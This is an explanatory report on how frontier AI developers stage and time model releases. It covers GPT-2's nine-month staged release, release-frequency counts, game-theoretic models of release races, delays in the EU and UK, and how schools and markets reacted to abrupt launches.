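# How frontier AI developers time and stage the release of new models

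## What a model release is, and where staged release came from

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose when to release each model, who gets it first, what restrictions apply and how much warning everyone else gets. They can release a model to the whole public at once, or they can use staged release, in which each step reaches more people, offers more capability or has fewer restrictions than the last. The practice took shape in 2019, when OpenAI released a text generator called GPT-2 in stages over nine months.

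### From the end of training to retirement

Training sets a model's weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. When training ends, the developer has them in a large file, which it can run, copy, alter or keep private.

In *internal deployment*, the developer's own staff and systems use a finished or nearly finished model before outsiders have it. When OpenAI (2020) announced that customers could apply to use GPT-3, many of its own teams were already using the model through the same interface. In *outside testing*, the developer gives people outside the company access to the model so they can look for faults and dangerous abilities. GPT-3's outside testers included researchers at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

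In a *limited preview*, only a chosen group of outside organisations can use the model. GPT-3 entered this stage on 11 June 2020 as a "private beta", with companies such as Reddit and the study-app maker Quizlet among the first users. In *general availability*, any ordinary customer can use the model, by subscription or through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send text to the model and get an answer back. GPT-3 reached this stage seventeen months later, on 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in the countries it served.

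*Retirement* is when the developer stops offering the model. It can happen abruptly. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the "surprise deprecation" of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, for consumers using ChatGPT, the company's chatbot.

In practice, developers can run these stages at the same time or skip one. Academics, for example, tested GPT-3 while customers were using the preview.

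### What a developer can stage, and what it can take back

A developer can vary who has access to a model. In 2022, OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then to 1,000 more people a week, then to more than a million through a paid beta (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). By September, when OpenAI ended the waiting list, the system had over 1.5 million users.

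A developer can also release capability in steps, by publishing a small version of a model before a large one or by reserving certain abilities for vetted users, as trusted access programmes do. It can also start with strict safeguards (trained refusals, automatic filters, monitoring, account checks) and relax them later. When GPT-3 became generally available, OpenAI still banned adult content because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. OpenAI said it planned to allow some adult content once its filters improved.

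How much a developer can learn from a release stage and then correct depends on where the model's weights are. A hosted model's weights stay on servers the developer controls. Users send prompts and receive only the answers, so the developer can cancel an account, add a filter, substitute a repaired version or shut the model down for everyone. Open weights are parameters published for download, and the developer cannot change or shut down the copies. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists as a separate source of risk that nobody can decommission a model once its weights are public, whether the developer or a thief published them.

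Theft and leaks can cut a staged release short. Stability AI planned to run its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers for a while before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue almost any opening with a page or so of coherent prose, though it sometimes lost the thread or made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Researchers at the time normally published their trained models, but on 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withhold the full weights, training data and training code. It feared that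 people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

The company expected others to reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

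The February post contains no schedule for releasing the larger versions. The phrase "staged release" appears in an update that OpenAI added in May. OpenAI's final report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the whole nine months as one staged process, which makes the events sound more orderly than they were.

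| Step in 2019 | Size of the model published | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| 20 August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, the updated report |

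(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) supplies the day of the last step.)

Bigger models wrote more reliably, so OpenAI would watch what people did with a smaller one before deciding whether to release the next size up. In May it judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than its predecessor but much less risky than the full model, and noted that many others could already train something similar.

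### What the partners found in the intervals

Four universities and institutes studied the large models while only the small ones were public. Under the partnership contract, they could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research, had to send OpenAI an update every four weeks, and had to show it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

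Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that in an early experiment, 72% of one group found its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. But a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. In a follow-up, the researchers used an automatic filter instead, which is closer to how disinformation would be mass-produced. OpenAI published the credibility scores in November: 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The first doubling in size added 0.65 points and the second added 0.19. OpenAI cited this small second gain as a reason to release the full model. This is one of the clearest cases in the GPT-2 release of a stage informing the next decision, though the survey measured only how believable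 the text seemed, and cost and speed also matter to propagandists.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), and the resulting models produced synthetic propaganda for each ideology. The other two partners were still doing their research, the University of Oregon on bias and the University of Texas at Austin on statistical detection.

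The best detector in OpenAI's own research recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but the company thought a deployed system would need 99.9% or better. At 95%, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and a detector is right about 95% of posts of either kind, it catches 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 495 human ones.

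### What the final report found about misuse

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three tiers: curious or ideological people with little skill, programmers able to build a tool such as a spam bot, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. OpenAI then monitored public websites and forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. Its staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but those people showed little technical understanding. The staff attributed the discussion to the press coverage in February, and it had declined by mid-May. They found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The report describes this as "minimal evidence of misuse".

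That finding is good evidence about the lower two tiers but weak evidence about the top one, since state agencies do not plan on open forums. The paper acknowledges this and adds that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Neither the finding nor anything else in the record shows whether the delay helped. The nine-month delay may have prevented abuse, or GPT-2 may have been of little use to abusers, since it was still hard to make it produce convincing messages without constant human correction.

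### The criticism at the time

Within a day of the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Many held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The first claim is hard to sustain given GPT-2's result on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage. Its perplexity (an error measure where lower is better) was 8.6, compared with the previous record of 99 and a human score of 1 to 2. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* used this result to argue for withholding the full model.

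The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity was stronger. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo. Many stories about an AI too dangerous to release then appeared on the same day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that some journalists had used the full model before academics could, and that OpenAI had published a bullet list of dangers instead of a risk assessment. The EFF also criticized the phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it and then publishing it. In this case there was no vendor to make a fix, and in February OpenAI had not set a date for publication.

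In The Gradient, Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) argued on principle for releasing GPT-2. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, where restricting access is the only defence, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Zhang gave the example of Photoshop, which led people to doubt photographs. On this view, secrecy about GPT-2 delayed the public awareness that would make it less dangerous. Zhang would still have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

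By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a full-size model but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Leahy conceded in *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than the original. Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, had never worked on language models before, but they published the weights of their replication in August, before OpenAI released its own. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reports scores similar to GPT-2's on most datasets.

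Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because the best detectors of generated text were the models themselves. OpenAI's experiments partly support this, because detectors trained on text from small models did worse on text from large ones. But the company had published samples from all four model sizes in May, so outsiders could build detectors without the weights. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that staging had achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent.

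That verdict seems fair, and OpenAI nearly agreed with it. Larger language models were already public by November, but the company wrote that it had completed the last step anyway to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

### From model size to access

OpenAI could not take back GPT-2's weights once it had published them, so it could stage the release only by publishing larger versions over time. With GPT-3, it kept the weights and sold access. It said that the income would pay for research, that small firms could not run so large a model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse. It reviewed each customer's product before launch, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it, and it cut off uses such as harassment and spam. By September 2020, it had received tens of thousands of applications for access and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, as OpenAI (2020) announced.

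Irene Solaiman, first author of the GPT-2 report, had moved to the AI company Hugging Face by February 2023, when she arranged the choices on a scale of six levels:

1. Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists. Google's image generator Imagen was closed but publicly announced.
2. Gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2.
3. Hosted access through a simple interface, as with ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney.
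4. Access through an API, which allows more research and still lets the developer track and limit use. GPT-3 began here.
5. Downloadable. The weights are public but other parts, such as the training data, may not be. Meta's OPT-175B is an example.
6. Fully open. Everything is public, as with BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 researchers built together.

More open releases let outsiders audit a system more thoroughly but give its developer less control over harm, while more closed releases concentrate power in a few large companies. Solaiman found that language models had tended towards closed release since GPT-2, especially powerful models from large companies. The second level, staged release, doesn't quite fit with the others because it is a way of moving between levels. GPT-2, for example, went through a staged release and ended up downloadable.

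OpenAI added a long wait before GPT-4's first public release. According to its system card for the model, a document on the model's risks and tests, work on a safer launch began in early August 2022. The company had testers look for flaws in several versions as an attacker would, a practice called red teaming. It also trained the model to refuse certain requests and set up monitoring around it. It launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Reported lengths for this work differ because they count different things. The GPT-4 paper, as quoted on LifeArchitect's page *GPT-4*, reports eight months of safety research and risk assessment, while the launch announcement reports six months of alignment work, which drew partly on lessons from ChatGPT, opened to the public in the meantime. During the wait, OpenAI tested GPT-4 internally and with people it invited. Unlike with GPT-2, it released no smaller versions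 to the public.

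## How often frontier models are released, and where they arrive late

OpenAI released GPT-4 33 months after it opened GPT-3 to its first customers. By 2026 it was releasing a new main model about every seven or eight weeks, and several competitors were releasing theirs just as often.

### Why the industry count runs ahead of any one company

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models released by seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot) between March 2023 and July 2026. It treats a family launched on one day as one release. The average gap between consecutive releases from any of the seven was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

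Counting a wider range of models gives shorter gaps between releases. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* used a tracker with 223 releases from ten developers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists 338 frontier and major open-weight releases from January 2025 to October 2026, or about one every two days.

No single company releases models nearly that often. The gap between releases across the industry is short because the companies' release rates add up. If companies release every g₁, g₂, g₃ days and so on, the industry gap G follows from 1/G = 1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + 1/g₃ + … Seven companies that each release every 56 days together produce one release every 8 days. If seven more join at the same pace, the gap falls to 4 days, even though no company releases more often.

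Segreto puts OpenAI's average gap between releases at 103 days in 2024, 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's at 116, 55 and 29. Google's gap widened in 2026. Segreto calls the industry figure "largely a composition effect", meaning that it reflects the number of companies. That explains why the industry's gap of 8 days is so much shorter than Anthropic's 29 or OpenAI's 35, but it explains less of the trend. From 2024 to 2026 the industry gap shrank by a factor of 3.6, OpenAI's by 2.9 and Anthropic's by 4, so the two leading companies did speed up. Segreto also points out that some of the speedup may be a one-off, because companies stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began to ship smaller updates.

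These counts involve judgement. Segreto lists no frontier language model from Meta after April 2025, for instance, while the research organisation Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark under April 2026.

### OpenAI's intervals, and the size of each step

One secondary count puts the median gap between OpenAI releases at 170.5 days in 2023, 84.5 in 2024, 58 in 2025 and 49 in 2026. The first and last figures match calculations from announcement dates. The 2023 median appears to be the midpoint of only two gaps: 104 days from ChatGPT (30 November 2022) to GPT-4, and 237 days from GPT-4 to the announcement of GPT-4 Turbo (6 November 2023). The 2026 figure matches the median of three gaps, ending with GPT-5.5 in April.

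The table below lists OpenAI's main numbered models since GPT-5, with Epoch AI's dates. It leaves out the smaller "mini" and "nano" versions and the more expensive "Pro" ones. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

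| Model | Release date | Days since previous | ECI score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.7 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.1 | +2.4 |

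OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, according to the dates in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol is a cheaper general model, not a new top tier. The median gap between releases for 2026 up to September is 52.5 days if GPT-6.1 Sol is included and 56 days if it is not. Segreto's average of 35 days implies about six releases in the months where the table has four, so Segreto must have counted some models the table leaves out.

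The time between releases is a poor guide to how much better the next model is. The largest gain in the table (3.7 points) and the smallest (0.3) both came after 28 days. GPT-5.1 arrived after 98 days and scored no higher than GPT-5. Some of this variation is noise, since Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.4 alone runs from 154.6 to 158.4.

Scores rise more steadily over longer periods. Epoch finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it has risen by about 14 points a year. A company that kept to the trend would have gained about 1.7 points per release at OpenAI's average gap between releases for 2024, and about 1.3 points at its gap for 2026. By this rough estimate, the gaps shrank by two thirds but the gain per release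 shrank by only a fifth, because progress sped up.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measures how long a developer takes to beat its own best score on a given benchmark, which is closer to what users would notice than the time between releases. From 2023 to 2026 the median was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic and 3.6 for Google. These times are longer than the companies' recent release gaps, partly because the period includes the slower early years and partly because not every release improves on every benchmark.

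ECI scores published at different dates are not directly comparable, because Epoch refits the whole index as new models and tests are added. GPT-4 scored 126 in the data Epoch used in September 2026, but 122 in a later version charted by Globaia, in which Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November. Subtracting a score in one version from a score in the other would give a difference that comes partly from the refitting.

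### What sets the date

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to finish it, have enough computing capacity to serve it, and have test results it is willing to defend. GPT-4's safety work, for example, took at least six months. These requirements set the earliest possible release date. Competitors' plans can move the launch by days or weeks, but not to before that date.

The best-documented case is GPT-5.2. On 18 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and added it to its products, including Search, the same day. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman wanted a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and asked staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

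Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the memo set the release date. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, but that the model had "been in the works for a while". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that customers including Harvey, Notion and Shopify had already tested it for several weeks, which means OpenAI had a working model before the memo. However, Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, which summarizes a report in The Verge, says competitive pressure had brought the planned launch forward from later in December. It adds that the date could still slip because of development problems, server capacity or competitors' announcements.

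The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.2 in ten days but could have chosen to launch a nearly finished model two weeks early. The denial is a better explanation of why the model existed than of its Thursday release date.

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called them "dueling models". The shared date alone is not strong evidence that the companies timed their releases to compete, because if the 23 releases in Segreto's count for 2026 had fallen on random days, about one pair would have shared a date. Releases only minutes apart are less likely to be a coincidence, which suggests that at least one company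 had a model ready and was waiting for the right time to release it, though no public evidence establishes which.

Launches also cluster around calendar events. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese releases around Lunar New Year, when people in China spend more time online. In February 2026, the wave included Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu's GLM-5. The paper presents Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as following this wave, but both came out before Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5.

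Competitors' launches matter more when the leading models are close in performance. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. A single release can therefore change which model is first, and the lead may be brief. On Epoch's index, Gemini 3 Pro held the record for 23 days before OpenAI took it back.

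### A formal model of the race to release

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, treats the choice of date as a game between two companies. Both start developing a model at time 0, and each chooses when to release. The longer a company waits, the better its model, with diminishing returns. Whoever releases first gets a share α of the market, where α is more than one half, and the other company gets 1 − α. If they release together, they split the market equally. A company that releases at time t earns

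profit = e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × market share

where q(t) is the model's quality, v is what customers will pay for that quality, and e^(−rt) makes later money worth less. Releasing also harms society, and the harm shrinks as quality rises. The companies ignore this harm, but an imagined social planner counts it.

Qi works through an example in which the first company gets 70% of the market. Time has no real-world unit here, so only the comparisons matter:

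- A company with no competitor would release at 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay.
- The planner would wait until 2.64, because of the harm.
- With two companies, the first release comes at 0.38, when the model has reached about a third of its maximum quality.

If both companies plan to release at 2.40, either can take 70% of the market instead of half by releasing slightly earlier. The other can then release earlier still, and so on. This undercutting stops at 0.38, where releasing first with a poor model is no better for a company than letting its competitor go first and following at 2.40 with a good one.

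Nearly all of the result comes from the assumption that going first wins a larger share. Ignoring the harm to society moves the release only from 2.64 to 2.40; the race accounts for the rest. If the first company's share falls from 70% to 55%, the same equation puts the first release at about 1.05, and at 50% there is no race. The size of the real advantage is uncertain, but it may be modest, since Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Google's launch hurt OpenAI less than Altman had feared. The model also gives each company only one release, whereas a real developer that loses one round can try again in two months.

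The safety conclusion in Qi's model depends on a different assumption, that better AI models are always safer and a perfect one does no harm. This is reasonable for harm from errors and unfinished safeguards, but not for misuse, where a more capable model may do more damage. If harm grows with capability, longer development alone does not necessarily make a release safer.

The model's payoffs also contradict Qi's claim that both companies release at time 0.38, which the paper uses to explain clusters of launches such as the one in November 2025. A company that releases at 0.38 alongside its competitor earns about 0.15, but if it waits until 2.40 and accepts the smaller share, it earns about 0.21, so one of them should wait. The model explains well why the first release comes too early, but it predicts that the second will come later, so it doesn't explain the clusters.

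In Qi's model, a minimum quality standard can bring the release to the planner's date. A compulsory waiting period makes outcomes worse if developers must freeze the AI model during the wait, because they then finish earlier to keep their place in the queue. It improves them if developers can keep working on the AI model while they wait. Qi also finds that a larger first-mover advantage shortens staged releases, since developers lose sales during every week of limited access.

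Companies might escape the race by agreeing to slow down. Qi finds that voluntary commitments can push the release date back to 2.40 or later, provided everyone can see whether a company has kept its word. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines that condition in a model of development speed rather than release dates. In this model, it is always a stable outcome for every company to race. An agreement to keep to a safer pace cannot hold when the risk of catastrophe is low. At intermediate risk, it holds only if others detect cheating quickly enough, and at high risk it can hold however slow detection is. The paper concludes that companies can gain from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

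### Late arrival in Europe

A model's release date usually means its release date in the United States. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the availability of models in the EU and the UK with their availability in the US. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It records which models came late or not at all, and uses public sources to judge the most likely main cause in each case.

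GovAI found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. The dataset has 68 cases of delay or non-release, which is about the sum of the EU and UK cases implied by the overall percentages, so a model held back in both places seems to count twice. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as limited computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product. The other three have no stated main cause.

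The 11% figure counts a short delay the same as a permanent absence, and a minor model the same as a flagship. The record is much better for the most capable models. The UK never waited for the model ranked highest on Epoch's index. The EU waited once, in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app there 71 days late, but European developers could use the model through the API from the same day as Americans. On the September 2026 version of the index, GPT-4 Turbo overtook Claude 3 Opus after about 40 days, so European web users lacked the top model for only part of the wait. In 2026, though, OpenAI's typical gap between main models is shorter than 71 days, so a similar delay could leave a region a full model behind.

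Most of the regulatory cases involve data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025 and became enforceable only in August 2026, after the study period.

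Public sources give limited evidence of why a model was delayed or withheld, because companies choose which reasons to give and some have an interest in blaming regulators. In a statement carried by Space War, for instance, Meta said it would withhold a multimodal Llama model from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The statement is good evidence that Meta withheld the model but weaker evidence of why, because Meta was in dispute with European regulators over its use of public data for training. When a company gives no reason, researchers have to infer one. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and says the main cause need not be the only one.

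The UK and the EU have broadly the same data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but Arnal, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, argues that the difference between them lies in how regulators apply it. The UK quickly decided that Meta could train on public data from its own services, while the European Data Protection Board took months to issue an opinion. This partly supports GovAI's reading that slow clarification and tougher enforcement held models back in the EU more than the text of the law did. But the UK is also a single English-speaking market, which makes it an easier place to launch regardless of regulation.

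Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, said policymakers should weigh such delays when designing AI rules. By then the delays had become rarer. GovAI found that no publicly released model arrived late in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that regulators had clarified the rules, or that the companies had become more commercial and better at compliance. Meanwhile, access to the most capable models had begun to depend on trusted access programmes for selected organisations and on the US government, whose export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. GovAI thinks US national security concerns may now limit Europeans' access more than European regulation does.

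## How an abrupt release disrupts institutions

After an abrupt release, institutions such as schools, banks and ministries have to deal with a capability they haven't prepared for. How well they cope depends on how long they take to respond and how much warning they get.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes society's response to AI risks as a cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. If a school district needs 200 days to complete this cycle and hears of a new capability 50 days before students can use it, the district is unprepared for 150 days. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI may create problems faster than institutions can complete the cycle. They recommend staged release because it gives society more time.

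More warning removes only part of the harm, because some of it comes from what the model can do. Once a free program can write a passable essay, a take-home essay is weaker evidence of what a student knows, even if teachers heard about the program early. Surprise causes further harm, such as rushed bans, skipped tests and specialists pulled off other work. These two kinds of harm are hard to separate, because nobody can rerun a launch with more notice. Institutions can also be slow to act when they have enough time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people understood the danger.

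### How long institutions take to respond

Software patching is the fastest and best measured of the processes considered here. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an article on the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cyber agency CISA lists as already in use by attackers, down from 38%. The surge in AI-assisted bug hunting cannot explain the slowdown, because the data predate it.

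The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, reports that frontier models can now build a working attack in minutes or hours, where experts used to need days or weeks (*Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026*, 2026). Software makers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it. If an attack exists within hours of publication, an organisation that patches at the median speed is exposed for about six weeks.

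Banks are slower to check the mathematical models behind lending and risk decisions. RMA (2024), an association of bank risk managers, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly in North America. Half said their banks validated the highest-risk models every two years, a quarter said yearly, and a quarter said less often. Just over half of the banks validated the lowest-risk models every five years. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about 13 new main models in the two years between validations.

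Those figures are intervals between routine checks, so they don't show how fast a bank could act if it had to. Evidence on how long the process itself takes is only anecdotal. *Reengineering model validation to unlock AI ROI*, a page by Domino, which sells software for this work, mentions one bank that took eleven months to get a finished model into use.

Binding rules take years to write and apply. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the computer systems of banks and other financial firms, dates from December 2022. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) reports that it has applied since 17 January 2025, 25 months later. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, dates from October 2024 and will apply in full only in December 2027, about 38 months later. Neither figure includes the time legislators spent drafting and negotiating.

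UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, and found that fewer than 10% had formal guidance on generative AI. The research organisation RAND found that 23% of US school districts had trained teachers on the subject by autumn 2023 and 48% by autumn 2024, about two years after the release.

### Schools after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, with no advance notice to schools. The Los Angeles school district blocked it on 12 December while officials assessed the risks. On 3 January 2023, New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, confirmed that it had blocked the site on school devices and networks. The city reversed course on 18 May. Its schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote on the education news site Chalkbeat that "knee-jerk fear"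 had overlooked the technology's potential to help students and teachers.

The ChatGPT bans gave officials time to think but covered only school equipment. Students could still use ChatGPT on their phones, so the bans probably did more to limit use in lessons than cheating at home. New York announced its ban 34 days after ChatGPT's release and dropped it 135 days later. A district with half a year's notice might have skipped the ban and begun the term with guidance.

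Teachers moved faster than their employers. In a Walton Family Foundation poll in February 2023, 51% of US teachers said they had used ChatGPT. Students seem to have taken it up more gradually. The Pew Research Center found that 13% of American teenagers had used it for schoolwork by autumn 2023 and 26% a year later. The share of districts with teacher training also doubled over that year, which suggests that schools were less far behind their students than the bans implied.

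Researchers at Stanford University had surveyed high-school students about cheating for years before ChatGPT was released. Typically, 60% to 70% said they had cheated in some way in the previous month, and in 2023 that share stayed about the same or fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden wave of cheating, but it relies on students' own reports. It also can't show whether students who used to copy from each other had switched to a chatbot, or whether they were learning less.

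ChatGPT was also less of a technical surprise than it seemed. GPT-3 could already write essays, and OpenAI had opened it to developers without a waiting list a year earlier. The new parts were a free web page, a chat format that needed no skill, and enormous publicity. Schools could have prepared in 2021 if anyone had told them what to look for, so they lacked warning partly because a capability already on sale had gone unnoticed. The bans and reversals can reasonably be blamed on surprise, but schools would have had to redesign homework and exams even if the release had been gradual.

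### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Claude Cowork

Investors can act within minutes, so a slow decision process does not explain a market shock. A sudden fall in a company's share price can combine a lasting change in what investors think the company is worth with an overreaction that later reverses. A company whose product AI can replace loses value whether the news comes in one day or over a year, so only the overreaction is a harm caused by surprise. Other news usually makes the overreaction hard to separate from the lasting change.

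The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 17%, and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The Nasdaq Composite index fell about 3% the same day. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could match American models cheaply, AI companies would buy fewer chips. Nvidia's shares rose 9% the next day, and by 20 February they had regained about 90% of the loss.

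The crash in Nvidia's shares is hard to describe as a reaction to an unannounced release, because R1 had been public for a week and DeepSeek had published its estimate of training costs with an earlier model in December. DeepSeek did receive more attention just before the crash, as its app climbed to the top of Apple's US download chart. The recovery is consistent with an overreaction, but large technology companies also announced heavy spending on AI computing in the following two weeks, which would have lifted Nvidia's shares anyway.

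A year later, shares in software companies fell after Anthropic expanded Claude Cowork, its recently launched agent for office work. On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic added plug-ins to automate legal, sales, marketing and data tasks. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported that shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell nearly 18% the following Tuesday. Shares in RELX, a British competitor, fell 14%, their steepest one-day drop since 1988, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares*. Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) reported that the fall continued on Wednesday.

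Anthropic's plug-ins were the obvious trigger, but the sector was already in trouble:

- Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026) wrote that US software shares "sank further" that Tuesday, so the slide had begun earlier.
- Thomson Reuters had lost nearly half its value over the previous year, as Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* pointed out. A Canadian bank had also cut its price target from C$300 to C$190 earlier that week.
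- Cowork itself had been out for two weeks, and the worst fall came on the second trading day after the plug-ins appeared.

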